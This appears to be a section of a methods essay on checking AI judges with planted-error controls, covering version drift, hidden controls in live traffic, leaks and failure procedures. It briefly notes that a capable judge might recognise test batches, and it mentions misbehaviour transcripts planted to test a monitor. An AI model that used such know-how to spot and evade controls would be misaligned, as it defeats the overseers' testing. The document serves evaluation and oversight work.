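> From 14 to 16 September, Model M (version 3.2, default settings, through the provider's own service) compared 100 randomly chosen summaries with the original emails and flagged none. It did not see attachments. The appendix gives the prompt and cut-off. In the same week, we gave it 200 other summaries, each with one planted error. Two models wrote the errors and a person checked every one. Five other judges caught 70% of the planted errors on average. Model M caught 75 of 80 wrong amounts or dates (94%, 95% interval 86% to 98%), 64 of 70 invented statements (91%, 82% to 97%) and 5 of 50 missing conditions (10%, 3% to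 22%). It also flagged 4 of the same 200 summaries before the errors were added, and 5 of 200 harmless rewordings. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, at most about 4% of summaries contain a wrong amount or date, and at most about 4% an invented statement. The result sets no limit on how many summaries leave out a condition. We did not test for misleading emphasis.

The statement gives upper limits instead of a single corrected pass rate because the usual correction would produce an error rate slightly below zero. Each limit is the highest plausible flag rate divided by the lowest plausible sensitivity. For missing conditions, the limit is above 100%, so every summary could be missing a condition and the judge might still have flagged none, which readers could not have known from the original claim.

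### Datasheets for judges

Makers of measuring instruments publish datasheets that list each instrument's range, accuracy and operating conditions. AI researchers have adapted the idea for datasets and models, and Usami and colleagues extend it to judges. For each property reported, they require a test that the judge could fail and a description of the consequences of that failure in use. For example, a needless tie may do little harm when a team is choosing between two similar drafts, but a lot when the system must pick a winner.

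They also define a judge as a particular combination of model weights, prompt format, grading criteria, text-generation settings, the program that reads the verdict and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these produces a different judge, which needs its own datasheet.

A datasheet describes a judge across many uses, while the minimum report describes the evidence behind one result. Publishing both would save evaluators from repeating the technical details and warn them of known blind spots. But the datasheet can't replace controls drawn from the material being evaluated, because a judge's error rates depend heavily on that material.

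### When to repeat the test

The clearest reason to run the controls again is a new version of the judge. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. In a small sample, Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 82% of the papers, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave them to 12%. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the same two versions. It fell by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 submissions. Rerunning either Opus version on the small sample changed its decision on only one paper, so chance doesn't explain the drop.

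After being told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. But the two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another set of 57 papers, so a ranking is more likely than a cut-off to stay valid after an upgrade. The conference had not announced its decisions, so it is not yet clear which version was more accurate. But if a rejection counts as a flag, an evaluator who applied the old version's error rates to the new version's verdicts would conclude that the papers had become much worse.

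Not every upgrade has such a large effect, and OpenAI's models accepted few papers in every generation. But even a minor update can matter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Yang, Hou and Yang found no robust improvement between successive releases of the MiniMax models they tested as judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

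The evaluator should also repeat the test after changing the prompt, the grading criteria or the information the judge sees. A change to the system being scored is easier to overlook because the judge stays the same, but the new system may make subtler mistakes, or kinds of mistake that the old controls didn't include.

A hosted judge model can change without the evaluator doing anything. Usami and colleagues could confirm the model name that a service reported, but not that the weights had stayed the same. Regular tests are therefore necessary even when nothing seems to have changed. Li and colleagues propose a framework, MedJUDGE, that includes regularly running the judge on a fixed set of cases with known answers and raising an alert if performance moves more than 5% from its baseline. They also recommend recalibrating every quarter for moderate-risk uses and monitoring continuously for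 high-risk ones.

A 5% threshold would cause many false alarms on a small set of new controls. If a judge's true sensitivity is still 90%, its measured sensitivity on 50 new items will fall below 85% about one time in eight. Rerunning the same 50 items gives a steadier comparison because the evaluator can see which verdicts changed. New items are still needed to check whether the judge does well only on the old ones, so a regular test should include some of each.

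Fixed controls also help explain a rise in the flag rate on real outputs, which may occur because the outputs have become worse or because the judge has become stricter. Since the text of the controls never changes, a change in their flag rate suggests that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to distinguish the two causes, and simulates a stricter judge by instructing it to penalise every error it notices.

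### Unannounced controls in live traffic

A separate test can miss faults in the system around the judge. In daily use, the software might cut off long documents, drop attachments or send some items to a cheaper model. A capable judge might also recognise a test batch. Mixing controls into the real work exposes them to the same conditions as everything else. Anthropic did this when it added five transcripts of simulated misbehaviour to a day's traffic.

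Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection, to test the people who screen luggage. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has decided, the software shows a message that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it. The screener then has to check the image again without the inserted picture, since the bag could contain a real threat.

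The message helps train the screener, but an evaluator who wants to reuse a control should not tell the judge the answer. An item planted in an AI system can also have wider effects than a picture on a screen, because other software may act on it or store it.

| What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Planted errors raise the published error rate | List every control in a separate register, remove them all before calculating results, and check that the numbers match |
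| Someone acts on a planted error | Stop the item after the verdict, and tell anyone who reviews the flag as soon as they have decided |
| A planted agent run makes a real payment | Use a recorded run that has no access to live tools |
| The real item goes unchecked | Judge the unaltered original as well |
| A model learns from the planted item | Exclude the control, its clean twin and the judge's verdicts on both from all training and tuning data |
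| The judge can tell which items are controls | Give controls the same format as real items, and keep the register where the judge can't search it |

Leaving the controls in the data can badly distort a result. If a judge flags 100 of 10,000 real outputs, the flag rate is 1.0%. If 50 controls are left in and the judge flags 45 of them, the rate rises to 1.4%.

### Expense, leaks and tuning

Running the controls usually takes little time or money. In one test by Usami and colleagues, two local models each returned 612 verdicts using roughly half a million tokens, one in about five minutes and the other in about 14. Even the clinical-note pipeline, at $0.45 a note, would process 200 controls for about $90. Most of the expense is in writing realistic errors and having people check them. A team with a small budget can test only the few types of error that would do the most harm and list the rest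 as untested.

Reusing controls spreads this cost, but the controls may leak into a judge's training data, especially if the evaluator publishes them. A judge that remembers a control could catch its error without being able to detect others like it. Guo found signs that models remember papers. Given only the titles of papers from an earlier conference, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. Among papers that had already been decided, Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 that it said it recognised, when five acceptances were expected. The Opus 4.6 result is only suggestive, because the model also claimed to recognise papers that first appeared months after its release.

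The evaluator can guard against leaks by keeping part of the control set private and replacing some of it regularly. If the judge does much better on old controls than on equally difficult new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. Outsiders can't check private controls, so the evaluator should publish a few examples at the start and the whole set once it is no longer in use.

Even without a leak, a team can overfit its judge to the controls by trying many prompts and keeping the best. If ten versions of a prompt each have a true sensitivity of 80% and their misses are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one will catch 45 or more of 50 controls, for an apparent sensitivity of at least 90%. The prompt search on clinical notes went wrong in a similar way. The team should therefore test the chosen prompt on controls held back from the search, and record every run on those held-back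 controls so that readers can see how many attempts came before the published one.

### When a control fails

The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% will miss about five of 50 controls in an ordinary week, so a single miss is not alarming. If ten or more misses count as a failure, a judge still at 90% will fail about one week in 40. A judge that has fallen to 80% will fail in just over half of all weeks, and one at 60% will fail almost every week. For a few controls, such as an empty answer or a tenfold overdose, a single miss should count as a failure.

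Usami and colleagues have a comparable rule for unusable verdicts. If more than 1% of a judge's verdicts are invalid, or any are missing, they put the judge on hold and certify nothing about it. They excluded one judge because 33 of its 612 verdicts were invalid, even though it had chosen the better answer 98% of the time. For missed errors, the response could be as follows:

1. Suspend the affected claim. If the judge passed on 1 June and failed on missing conditions on 1 July, nobody knows when it changed, so every claim about missing conditions since 1 June is in doubt. Claims about wrong amounts can stand if the judge still passes those controls.
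2. Check the control. Someone confirms that the item really contains the error, that it reached the judge intact and that the software read the verdict correctly.
3. Find the cause. The evaluator compares the judge's version, prompt and input with the records from the last successful test, and restores the old settings one at a time. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, in which case saved verdicts are the only basis for comparison.
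4. Repair the judge and test it on new controls. Repeating the failed ones until the judge passes would prove very little.
5. Rescore every output from the affected period, and publish the new figures beside the old ones.

If the repair doesn't work, people can check the outputs for missing conditions. If no one does, the evaluator should withdraw the claim about missing conditions and add them to the list of errors not tested.
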